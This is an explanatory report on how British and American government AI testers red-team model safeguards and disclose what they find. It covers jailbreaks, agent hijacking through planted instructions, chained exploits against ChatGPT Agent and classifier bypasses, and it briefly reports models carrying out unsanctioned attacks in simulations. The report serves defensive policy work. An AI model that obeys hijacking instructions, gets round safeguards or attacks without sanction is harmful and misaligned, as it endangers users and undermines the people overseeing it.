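# How government AI testers disclose safeguard weaknesses to developers and the public

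## Who tests AI safeguards for governments, and what they look for

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test advanced AI models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers add safeguards to keep people from using a model's knowledge of subjects such as chemistry or hacking to cause harm. Part of the two bodies' work is red-teaming, which means trying to get past these safeguards as an adversary would. When testers succeed, they have to decide whom to tell, how soon, and in how much detail.

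People who look for flaws in ordinary software have had to decide how to disclose them for decades, and they have settled practices for doing so. AI safeguards are newer, and it is less clear that those practices apply to them.

### The two institutes

The British government founded its institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, turning a research group called the Frontier AI Taskforce into a permanent body. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives two reasons for testing AI models inside government. AI companies were running most of the tests on their own models, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also involve national security and require very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold.

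Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the institute's present name on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the word "security" better fitted an institute concerned with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In July 2026 the government broke up the institute's parent department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government (UK government, *Machinery of Government changes*).

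The US AI Safety Institute dates from the same month as the British one. The Commerce Department announced it on 1 November 2023, at a summit hosted by Britain, according to ANSI's *NIST Issues Call for Participants in New AI Safety Consortium* (2023). It sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), which announced the change, criticised "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security and gave the new centre a narrower-sounding brief covering "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

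CAISI has since changed its name again. Its NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses the new name but still lists a 2026 assessment of a Chinese model as CAISI's work. The new name matches President Trump's official renaming of AI as "super intelligence" in late September 2026, reported in TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). The agency was still called CAISI when it tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards in 2025.

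Neither institute can order a company to fix anything. The British institute's founding paper says the institute "is not a regulator", will not certify any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for release decisions. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the institute's work with the two American companies as "voluntary collaborations". In October 2026, British ministers were still mostly urging companies to act. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told them in a speech that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", and promised to legislate where necessary. The measures announced with the speech, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), were mostly plans to explore new rules.

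American testing also rests on voluntary agreements, whose terms differ from company to company. In June 2026, an executive order asked developers to let the government examine new models for 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order did not create a licensing requirement, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, and developers can decline. The same paper notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, but lists this among the administration's other approaches, separate from the voluntary testing.

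A government tester who finds a weakness in a model's safeguards can report it, argue for a fix and perhaps publish something about it later, but the company decides what happens to the model. The company can also decline to join the next round of tests, which gives the government institutes a reason to stay on good terms with the firms whose safeguards they attack.

### Layers of safeguards

A model in public use normally has several protections, and they work in different ways.

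- **Trained refusals** are part of the model itself. During training, the company rewards the model for declining certain requests, and the habit stays with it.
- **Classifiers** are separate AI systems that read the user's requests or the model's answers and block the ones they judge harmful. A classifier can stop an answer that the model was willing to give.
- **Usage monitoring** looks across many conversations, for patterns that no single message would reveal.
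- **Account bans** remove a user whom the company has caught. They help only as far as that person has trouble opening another account.

Refusals and classifiers do their work in seconds, on a single exchange. Monitoring and bans act on a person, and may take days.

Because of this layering, a weakness in one safeguard may do no harm by itself. Suppose a tester finds a way to word a harmful request so that the model doesn't refuse it, but the classifier blocks the answer. Nothing harmful reaches anyone, but the company should still hear about the weakness because it was counting on both safeguards and only one worked.

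Suppose refusals stop 90 of every 100 harmful requests, and the classifier stops nine in ten of the rest. If the two layers fail independently, one request in 100 gets through. But if the disguise that fools the model also fools the classifier, the classifier adds nothing, and ten in 100 get through. Testing each layer separately can't show which case holds, so someone has to attack the whole system. The British founding paper provides for both realistic attacks on full systems and closer study of "individual safeguard components".

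A test can also make the public seem more exposed than it was. For example, a company might exempt a tester's account from bans so the work isn't interrupted, and the tester might then defeat the refusals and the classifier after an afternoon of failed attempts. An ordinary customer making the same attempts might have been banned within the first hour. The finding is real, but it covers only the refusals and the classifier, and a reader who doesn't know which safeguards were running can't judge how exposed the public was.

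A test that finds no weaknesses is even harder to interpret, because it shows only that those particular testers found none in the time they had. The British government conceded in 2023 that evaluations might never be able to "assure that safeguards are effective".

### Jailbreaks, hijacked agents and ordinary bugs

Testers come back with quite different sorts of discovery, and the differences affect who can repair them.

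A jailbreak, also called a safeguard bypass, is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, a homework tutor built on a chatbot might be meant to explain things but never write a pupil's essay, and a pupil might find a wording that gets it to write the essay anyway. Here the attacker is the user, who gets what they wanted.

Agent hijacking has a different victim, the person using the AI. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on someone's behalf, such as reading email or booking travel. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's messages, and one message contains a line, hidden from human readers, telling any AI system to end its summary with a pancake recipe. The agent adds the recipe. The recipe is harmless, but the agent has followed a stranger's instruction, and it may have access to the user's files or bank account. Refusing dangerous requests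 doesn't prevent hijacking, because a hijacker's instruction can look innocent. The agent has to distinguish its user's instructions from a stranger's.

AI products can also have the same bugs as any other web product. For example, a chatbot's website might show one customer the titles of another customer's conversations because the server doesn't check who is making the request. The model isn't involved, and an engineer with no AI experience could fix the bug.

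Official statements do not always separate these. NIST announced in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) that CAISI had helped the two companies to "identify security issues", which would cover all of them. NIST referred readers to the companies' blog posts for the actual improvements. Much of the public record likewise comes from the people who found a weakness or had to fix it.

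### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks also vary widely in how many requests they work for. A narrow jailbreak works for one request or a handful. In the homework example, it might produce an essay on one novel but fail on every other book. A universal jailbreak works for a wide range of requests, so a pupil who has it, or any friend who learns it, can get an essay on any subject.

The British red team mainly looks for universal jailbreaks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the team's work, Xander Davies contrasted these with one-off cases in which a model says something toxic. He is interested in methods that repeatedly give a user accurate, harmful help over many exchanges with the model. Someone attempting a dangerous project will have follow-up questions, so a trick that works only once is of limited use to them.

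*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 feature in The Star, described Davies's team breaking through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and getting hacking tips out of it in about six hours. The team are specialists, and an amateur would presumably need longer or might never manage it. But the effort goes into finding the method, and using it afterwards may take very little. If the method became public, amateurs would no longer have to find it themselves, which is the main reason for being careful about publication.

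In the same talk, Davies reported that a model's scores on tests of general ability only weakly predict how well it resists jailbreaks. The R² was 0.097, which means that ability accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance between models. Davies credits investment in safeguards instead. If that is right, developers can make their models more robust by working on safeguards, and telling them where those safeguards are weak can help.

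### Coordinated disclosure

Coordinated disclosure is the software security routine of reporting a flaw first to whoever can fix it and later to the public, on terms that the parties have agreed or announced. Suppose a researcher (the finder) notices that a calendar app shows private appointments to anyone who opens a shared link. The finder privately tells the company behind the app (the vendor), then keeps quiet for a period called the embargo. Many finders set a deadline on the embargo so that the vendor can't stall indefinitely. The vendor corrects the code and releases the correction, called a patch. One or both of them then publish an advisory, a short notice that lists the affected versions and urges users to update. Publishing the advisory before the patch would show strangers how to read people's calendars, but without any advisory, many users would keep running the old version because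 they wouldn't know they needed to update.

UK AISI has looked at whether AI companies could adopt this routine. In September 2025 it published *From bugs to bypasses* with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, building on the NCSC's existing guidance on software flaws. The two bodies liked the idea of programmes that invite outsiders to report jailbreaks, sometimes for a reward. They also warned that sorting and managing the reports could take a lot of work, and that a developer needs sound basic security first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

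As of August 2026, independent researchers still had no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Government testers are better placed because they already work with the companies' security staff and so know whom to contact.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. That seems fair for the particular jailbreak in the report, but similar ones are harder to stop. An engineer can fix the calendar bug by adding a missing check to a few lines of code, and anyone can open a shared link to see whether the fix works. A model's refusals come from a very large number of training examples, and nobody can point to the one that caused a jailbreak to succeed. The company can train the model against the reported trick, or teach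 a classifier to recognise it, but a reworded version may still get through. If the company tries to block rewordings too, it starts to block innocent requests, and the homework tutor refuses to discuss essays at all.

An embargo on a software bug can end when the patch is out, because the patch removes the danger for anyone who installs it. It is harder to say when an embargo on a jailbreak should end, because the developer may have blocked the exact method in the report while several close variants still work. A detailed advisory would then give attackers a good place to start looking for those variants.

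## Agreeing the terms before testing begins

Before testing begins, a government tester and a developer can agree on which models the tester will see, who may be told the results and whether anyone may publish them. Testing is voluntary, so the terms must be acceptable to the developer.

### The American agreements

The US institute announced its first agreements with developers in August 2024, one with OpenAI and one with Anthropic. Each was a memorandum of understanding, which records what the parties intend to do and often has no legal force. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda let the institute examine major new models before and after public release. The institute also planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. NIST summarised the memoranda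 without reproducing them, and its summary doesn't mention confidentiality or publication.

Under the Trump administration, the Commerce Department gave the renamed centre, CAISI, new instructions that included making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, according to SSTI, an American innovation policy nonprofit. CAISI then renegotiated its existing partnerships, presumably those with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST disclosed the revision on 5 May 2026 in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which also announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said that the revised terms reflected the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, but did not say which clauses had changed.

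The 2026 announcement says more about who may see the results. Evaluators from across government may take part in the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Their stated purposes include supporting voluntary product improvements and giving the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and international competition. A weakness found in one company's safeguards could therefore interest officials who have no part in fixing it. As in 2024, NIST described the agreements without releasing their text, and didn't say who may publish the results.

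By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST adds that developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can use such a version to find out what a malicious user could do with the model, but not to measure how well the missing safeguards would have worked. An agreement for "access" that doesn't specify the version may be of little use to a red team.

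### The British agreements

The British government published one of its agreements in full. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) came from DSIT, the science and technology department that was then UK AISI's parent. The short agreement is voluntary and not legally binding, and it runs for 36 months. It promises the institute "priority technical access" to Google DeepMind's most advanced models.

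The memorandum doesn't say how long before release the access begins, what the institute should do when it finds a weakness, or who may publish. It allows for "existing or future binding agreements", so the confidentiality terms may be in a separate contract. Much of the rest concerns Google's products. For instance, the company may offer a version of its Gemini model for government departments and will try to develop another based on England's national curriculum. The memorandum also states that taking part will neither help nor harm Google in competitions for public contracts.

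A separate memorandum covers joint research between UK AISI and Google DeepMind. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), the company's summary of the memorandum, lists shared access to proprietary models and data, and joint publications. UK AISI's own summary, *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, also promises joint publications. The planned research deals with monitoring a model's reasoning, AI's social and emotional effects, and its effects on the economy, so the promise to publish does not necessarily cover a jailbreak that the institute's red team discovers. Fortune (2025) suggested that such close collaboration might cast doubt on the institute's objectivity as a tester.

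UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft on 5 May 2026, the same day as CAISI's agreement with the company. According to the summary on UK AISI's blog, the partnership covers safeguard testing, evaluation of high-risk capabilities, and research on how society can withstand AI's effects.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, tried to standardise the US government's access to AI models. It gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattack and defence, and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, would use the classified process to decide which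 models are covered.

An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days for testing, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order allows 30 days for testing but sets no deadline for fixing or publishing what testers find. If testers found a jailbreak on day 28, the developer could still release the model two days later, because release doesn't require the government's approval.

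The order makes access subject to "nondisclosure requirements" and to protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, but has no matching provision for publishing what testers find. It allows agencies to share their assessments of cyber capabilities with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but doesn't cover findings about safeguards.

Officials finished the framework by early August and decided not to publish it. It was still unreleased on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders know about it mainly from people who attended or heard about White House meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported from such sources that the framework covers only closed models, meaning those whose developers don't let the public download them. It requires detailed logs of who uses a model under review, and officials from several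 parts of the administration take part.

According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), publishing detailed tests of hacking ability could help attackers assess or improve their own systems, but keeping the whole process confidential prevents customers and smaller developers from judging whether officials apply the rules consistently. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules". The security argument is a good reason to keep the tests themselves secret, but a much weaker reason to keep the terms of disclosure secret, since an attacker would learn nothing useful from a rule that developers have, say, 60 days before testers may publish.

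The order also created a clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. The administration launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). Agencies and companies use it to coordinate searches for software flaws, confirm what they find and distribute patches. The White House (2026) said at the launch that the clearinghouse had already begun taking in vulnerabilities.

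A clearinghouse suits jailbreaks less well than ordinary bugs, such as one in a chatbot's website. The order mentions only "software vulnerabilities", not safeguards. Much of the clearinghouse's work is also getting patches to the many organisations that run a piece of flawed software, whereas the developer of a closed model can change its safeguards centrally.

### Anthropic's promises to the US government

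Anthropic made its own commitments on 30 June 2026, in the post that announced the return of Claude Fable 5, a model it had suspended after the US government imposed export controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) makes four promises:

- The company will give designated government partners expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. They will be able to test the safeguards as well as the model before broad release, with Anthropic's technical staff working alongside them.
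- When someone identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, Anthropic will investigate quickly and notify the appropriate officials. It will let the government test the safeguards it builds in response, share its reports on malicious users before publishing them, and take part in the new clearinghouse.
- It will set up teams for joint research on AI security and provide computing power for government testing.
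- It will work with government and other companies on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

These promises are more specific about safeguards than anything in NIST's announcements. A government that can test the replacement safeguard doesn't have to rely on the company's claim that a fix works. But the company decides which jailbreaks are significant, and "quickly" could mean a day or a month. The company promises to notify officials, but not the public or other developers. The post also doesn't address whether government testers may publish weaknesses they find themselves.

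OpenAI also wanted firmer arrangements. In July, its global affairs chief, Lehane (2026), wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the government was already testing models before its framework was complete, and asked for a "consistent and repeatable approach".

### What the terms have to settle

The most contentious question is probably who may publish. A tester who needs the developer's consent can't warn the public about a weakness that the company would prefer to keep quiet, and readers have reason to doubt the favourable reports that do appear. Developers reasonably worry that a report might reveal how a classifier works, or include a detail that the tester doesn't realise would help attackers. A company that expects this may share less with testers. One compromise is to let the developer see a draft and ask for corrections or the removal of sensitive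 details, while the tester keeps control of the conclusions. For that to work, the agreement has to say who decides when the two disagree about what is sensitive.

The parties also need to agree on how long a delay in publication the developer may request. An open-ended embargo allows time for a proper fix, while a fixed deadline, as in software security, keeps the developer from stalling. They could set a deadline and allow extensions if the developer shows what it has done so far.

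When testers get access to a model before release, they and the developer also have to agree when the embargo on publishing a weakness starts. A weakness in an unreleased model doesn't yet expose the public, so waiting to describe it does little harm if the developer fixes it before launch. If the developer launches without fixing it, customers are exposed from that day, so it may make sense to count the embargo from the launch instead of from the day the testers reported the weakness.

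Sharing findings with other agencies can help. Specialists in biological weapons can judge whether a model's answer is dangerous, and a cyber-defence agency can watch for criminals using the same method. But each new recipient makes a leak more likely, and some recipients have powers or interests that worry companies. An intelligence agency might see some value in a bypass that stays open. Officials might also use a finding to restrict a product, as happened with Fable 5. Recipients can also be added after a company has signed, including some it might not have expected when it agreed to share its weaknesses with a technical agency. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office, and the arrangement raised concerns about the centre's independence.

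Other developers may also need to know about a jailbreak, because one that works on one company's model sometimes works on another's. But warning them can expose the first company's weakness to its competitors. A government institute that works with several developers can avoid this by trying the method on each developer's model and reporting privately to those whose safeguards fail. That takes more work, and the agreements would have to let testers reuse a method they developed on one company's system.

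Last, the terms should say whether the company will exempt testers' accounts from bans. An exemption saves testers from constant interruptions, but they don't learn whether the company's monitoring would have caught them. They could do most of their work on exempt accounts and then try their best method from ordinary ones. The company would have to keep the second part secret from some of its monitoring staff, who might otherwise recognise the testers and treat them differently.

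### Publishing without losing access

If a company responds to an unwelcome publication by withholding its next model until launch, the tester loses the chance to find weaknesses before release, when a fix would protect the most people. The tester can still use the model through an ordinary account once it is on sale, but may lose access to versions with safeguards removed and help from the company's engineers. Knowing this, the tester may leave out findings the company doesn't want published, even if the company never makes a threat.

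An institute can test open-weight models without the developer's cooperation, because anyone can download them. UK AISI has published assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, for example. An institute can be blunter about such models than about a closed model from a company whose cooperation it needs, and readers who compare its reports should take that into account.

Companies that walk away would also give up free expert testing, and people might suspect that they had something to hide. In the United States, they have to consider how the government might respond. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues that a company cannot realistically refuse a "voluntary" review once the White House decides that its model is a national security risk. 高 (2026) reported Ji's view in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* for the Chinese business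 outlet Yicai. The June export controls support her argument. Britain has no obvious equivalent power over American companies, so UK AISI probably depends more on goodwill than CAISI does.

Even so, UK AISI has published results that must have been unwelcome to companies. In February 2026 it described an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended AI systems. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. In an October post, it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned attack during the institute's own testing. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June to only a small group of trusted partners, so the institute evidently kept its access to the company's most sensitive models after the February publication. The Microsoft partnership also came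 after February.

This is some evidence that a tester can publish unwelcome findings and keep its access. But it is weaker than it looks, because the companies may have agreed to publication in each case, and the September and October posts cover how models behaved rather than how well their safeguards worked. An institute's published reports also can't show how often testers tone down findings to stay on good terms with a company, because doing so leaves no public trace.

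An agreement that gives testers the right to publish would help, because the company would have accepted publication in advance. But a company can still refuse to renew an agreement, or withdraw from one that isn't legally binding. A law requiring access would protect testers better, and Anthropic has said that rules for the industry should be "codified in strong regulation".

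## Reporting a finding and getting it fixed: the 2025 collaborations

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of the weaknesses government testers had found in their safeguards and what the companies had done about them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers separate work with CAISI on an AI agent and with UK AISI on safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers both institutes' attacks on the company's classifiers. The two posts are probably the fullest public record of how a finding gets from a government tester to an engineer who can fix the problem.

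The published details of the weaknesses come from the companies, which chose which examples to release. The AI Security Institute confirmed that the companies had given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards, and NIST credited CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements", but neither described any of the weaknesses.

### CAISI and ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released on 17 July 2025, is a version of the company's chatbot that carries out tasks on its own. It has a web browser running on a remote computer, a terminal for running code, and optional connections to services such as Google Drive. Users can log the agent in to their email or bank, so anyone who took control of it could act in their name.

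By July 2025, CAISI had spent more than a year testing what OpenAI's models could do in fields such as hacking and biology. That month it also began attacking the company's agents. OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent so that it could learn how the system was built, and CAISI later attacked the released version. OpenAI mentions no other special access in this case.

The team used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find two new software flaws in the product. In certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used the flaws to control the computer systems that the agent could reach during a session, and to impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. After further analysis, the team got past those protections by combining the flaws with planted instructions that hijacked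 the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time.

OpenAI credits the result to the team's mix of skills. That seems right, because a tester who looked only at the software might have dismissed the flaws as "unexploitable", and a jailbreak specialist might never have looked for them.

The hijacking part was less surprising, because OpenAI already knew that planted instructions would sometimes work on the model. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document published at launch, includes tests of how well the model resists such instructions without the product's other defences. In the hardest test, where a web page contained instructions to fetch sensitive information and pass it on, the model resisted 67% of the time. One version of Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, had resisted 75% of the time. OpenAI relied partly on filters, network restrictions and requests for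 the user's confirmation to limit the damage.

An attack that works half the time is more dangerous if the attacker can repeat it. If attempts were independent, the attacker would have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts, and about a 97% chance in five. Real attempts are not independent, since whatever makes an agent resist once may make it resist again. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes an experiment in which the centre tried five hijacking tasks on an agent built on one of Anthropic's models. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt per task to 80% with 25. OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts behind its figure, or say whether an attacker could have kept trying against the same user.

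CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. OpenAI doesn't say who received the report or what its engineers changed. They may have repaired both flaws or broken the chain at a single point. A one-day fix is plausible for the software flaws because OpenAI runs the agent's browser remotely, so users wouldn't have had to install a patch.

Nobody has eliminated hijacking yet, so OpenAI can't have done it in a day. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 hijacking attempts against 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model.

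The business day also covers only the time from report to fix. The product was already on sale when the team attacked it, so customers had been exposed since the flaws first appeared. If the attack dates from July, as OpenAI's account implies, that exposure had lasted two weeks at most. OpenAI doesn't say whether it checked its records for signs that anyone else had used the flaws.

### UK AISI and OpenAI's biological safeguards

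The British work with OpenAI lasted much longer, starting in May 2025 and continuing through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI treated both as capable of helping a novice cause severe biological harm as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that they were.

Besides trained refusals and account bans, the safeguards included a fast classifier that picked out conversations about biology. It passed them to a slower AI system, the monitor, which decided whether the user could see the answer. According to OpenAI, the monitor caught about 84% of what it should have on a deliberately hard set of examples.

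UK AISI's team, which combined red-teamers and biosecurity specialists, looked for universal jailbreaks that would defeat these layers. OpenAI gave the team:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not yet released
- helpful-only models, which are versions with certain protections, such as refusals, removed
- its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse
- the monitor's chain of thought, meaning the reasoning that the monitor writes out on the way to a decision
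- tests with particular safeguards switched off, including account bans.

The team produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described universal jailbreaks against the monitoring systems, which the testers found both by hand and with automated tools. Others described configuration errors that let harmful material enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. These errors are more like a missing check in an ordinary web application than a jailbreak, and the team found them by testing the whole product end to end.

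According to OpenAI's system cards, four rounds of attack and repair before ChatGPT Agent's launch turned up seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the product. OpenAI says it patched all seven. CAISI also had early access to the biological safeguards, but OpenAI credits the attack investigations to UK AISI.

In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported that UK AISI had found several jailbreaks that got past the model's refusals without making its answers worse. The monitor flagged the answers in most cases, but one jailbreak got past every layer of the model's biological safeguards. OpenAI wrote that this jailbreak "is being patched", so the company apparently released GPT-5 before it had finished the fix. It argued that anyone developing the jailbreak would have set off numerous flags and eventually lost their account.

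UK AISI and OpenAI staff met about once a week, often at short notice, and the testers dealt directly with the technical teams. The testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers attacked again. Between rounds, OpenAI built custom configurations so that the testers could follow up on earlier results.

OpenAI describes three kinds of fix. Its engineers changed the product, for example to correct the configuration errors. They corrected how the system enforced some policies, presumably where a rule was sound but the software applied it badly. They also trained some classifiers further on particular weaknesses. OpenAI measured its monitoring against the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found, which let it check whether its changes were helping.

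OpenAI does not say how long it took to fix the problems in any of these reports. If all four rounds before ChatGPT Agent's launch took place after the work began in May, they lasted an average of two or three weeks each. Some fixes may have taken a day and others most of the summer.

According to OpenAI, UK AISI believes the full moderation system became substantially stronger during the work. Towards the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and triggered a large number of moderation flags. OpenAI doesn't say how many flags there were, or how many hours the testers needed at the beginning and at the end. UK AISI welcomed the company's post but did not publish its own assessment alongside it.

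According to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, this was the first known case of a government body directly making a model safer. The July system card supports the claim that the model became safer, since OpenAI named specific attacks in it and said it had closed them. How safe the model was afterwards is harder to judge. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* points out that OpenAI fixed the weaknesses the testers found, but that it is unclear how hard it would be to find more. UK AISI reportedly thought attacks had become harder to find, which partly answers this question. The institute has since tested the safeguards of later models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

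### Both institutes and Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's main defence against jailbreaks is its Constitutional Classifiers, which block material that could help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples based on a written set of rules, the "constitution".

Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI several early versions of the classifiers and kept supplying newer ones. The institutes tested the classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and also found weaknesses after release. They had models with protection ranging from none to full, documents explaining how the safeguards worked, a record of known weaknesses, and the specific requests that Anthropic prohibits. They could also see the classifiers' scores in real time.

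Anthropic lists five examples of what the testers found. Hidden instructions could mislead the early classifiers, and coded or disguised requests could get past them. Some universal jailbreaks obscured both the request and the answer, using methods tailored to Anthropic's defences. Another universal jailbreak encoded harmful exchanges in a way that the standard detection methods missed. Finally, the testers built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic doesn't say which institute made each finding.

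During critical phases, Anthropic and the testers were in touch every day, and they held frequent technical sessions. The company doesn't describe any individual report.

The company patched the hidden-instruction weaknesses. It improved its detection of disguised requests and made targeted changes to its filters to address the jailbreaks that obscured requests and answers. It restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness behind the universal jailbreak that encoded exchanges. It was still using the automated system's jailbreak to improve its defences when it published the post.

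Anthropic gives no fix times either, but its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (May 2025) includes general estimates. The company expected to adjust a classifier within one to ten days in many cases, and to need weeks or months for a new kind of defence. Those estimates cover jailbreaks from any source, and Anthropic hasn't said whether it met them for the institutes' findings.

### How privileged access affects a finding

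In the British work with OpenAI and in both institutes' work with Anthropic, the testers had information that no customer gets. Classifier scores show how much this helps. Suppose a classifier blocks anything that scores above 50 out of 100, and a tester's rewording lowers a request's score from 95 to 70. An ordinary attacker would see only that both versions were blocked and conclude that the rewording had achieved nothing, but a tester who sees the scores knows that it helped and can build on it.

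A monitor's chain of thought can help even more, because it may show which part of the request led to the block. Disabling bans also saves time.

Helpful-only models don't refuse requests, so testers can concentrate on getting past the classifier first and deal with refusals later. Anthropic describes testers starting with unprotected models and then adapting their attacks to progressively stronger defences. Testers can also compare a jailbreak's output with the unprotected model's answers. The jailbreak is less of a threat if it produces only a vague or garbled version of those answers.

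All this makes testing faster, but it also means that a successful attack is weak evidence of how long an outsider would need to find it. OpenAI says that some of the failures UK AISI found would have been much harder for malicious users to discover. This is very likely true, though the company has an obvious interest in saying so.

FAR.AI, a research organisation outside government, spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT Agent and found three weaknesses, each of which let an attacker past some layers of safeguards but not all. It then spent 80 hours attacking GPT-5 through OpenAI's developer API. According to OpenAI, FAR.AI found a possible way around the monitoring, but using it made the model's answers much worse. UK AISI found a jailbreak that got past every layer. Its privileged access probably helped, but it also had months to work, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the difference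 was due to access.

Bans are an obstacle for ordinary attackers. During testing of ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI sent two days of red-teamers' traffic through its normal enforcement process. OpenAI says the process queued every tester active in those two days for human review, and staff banned their accounts. The company doesn't say whether those testers tried to avoid attention as a careful attacker would, for instance by spreading their attempts over several accounts.

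OpenAI's argument about flags also has a gap, because it covers only the flags people set off while developing a jailbreak. Someone who gets a finished jailbreak from a forum or a leak skips most of that stage and may set off few flags or none. So a developer shouldn't dismiss a jailbreak just because the testers needed classifier scores to find it.

An attacker might also try to avoid bans by practising on another company's model. In the hijacking contest, CAISI found that attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true, which suggests that this tactic has limits. Biological jailbreaks may not follow the same pattern.

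Privileged access makes a result more reassuring when testers find nothing. If a skilled team with the scores, the monitor's reasoning and unlimited attempts can't produce a universal jailbreak, outsiders will probably struggle too.

### Writing and sorting reports

Neither the companies nor the institutes attached a sample report to their September statements, but OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent system card describes a "rapid remediation" team responsible for assessing and fixing reported weaknesses. OpenAI says this may involve reproducing the jailbreak, confirming that the safeguards missed it, patching the automated systems, updating the company's policy and safety tests, and working out whether the model needs retraining.

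A report is usable if it lets that team do its work without coming back to the finder at every step. That suggests it should contain at least:

- **The full conversation or sequence of steps**, with the number of attempts and successes. Models don't give the same answer every time, so a team that tries a jailbreak once and fails may wrongly decide that it doesn't work.
- **The exact model and configuration**, including which safeguards were running. UK AISI did its early testing on an older model, o3, with earlier safeguards, and someone then had to establish which attacks also worked on ChatGPT Agent.
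- **The range of requests it works on**, and how the answers compare with a helpful-only model's.
- **Any privileged information the testers used**, and the flags they set off.
- **Each weakness in a chain**, described separately, so that the developer can fix them all.

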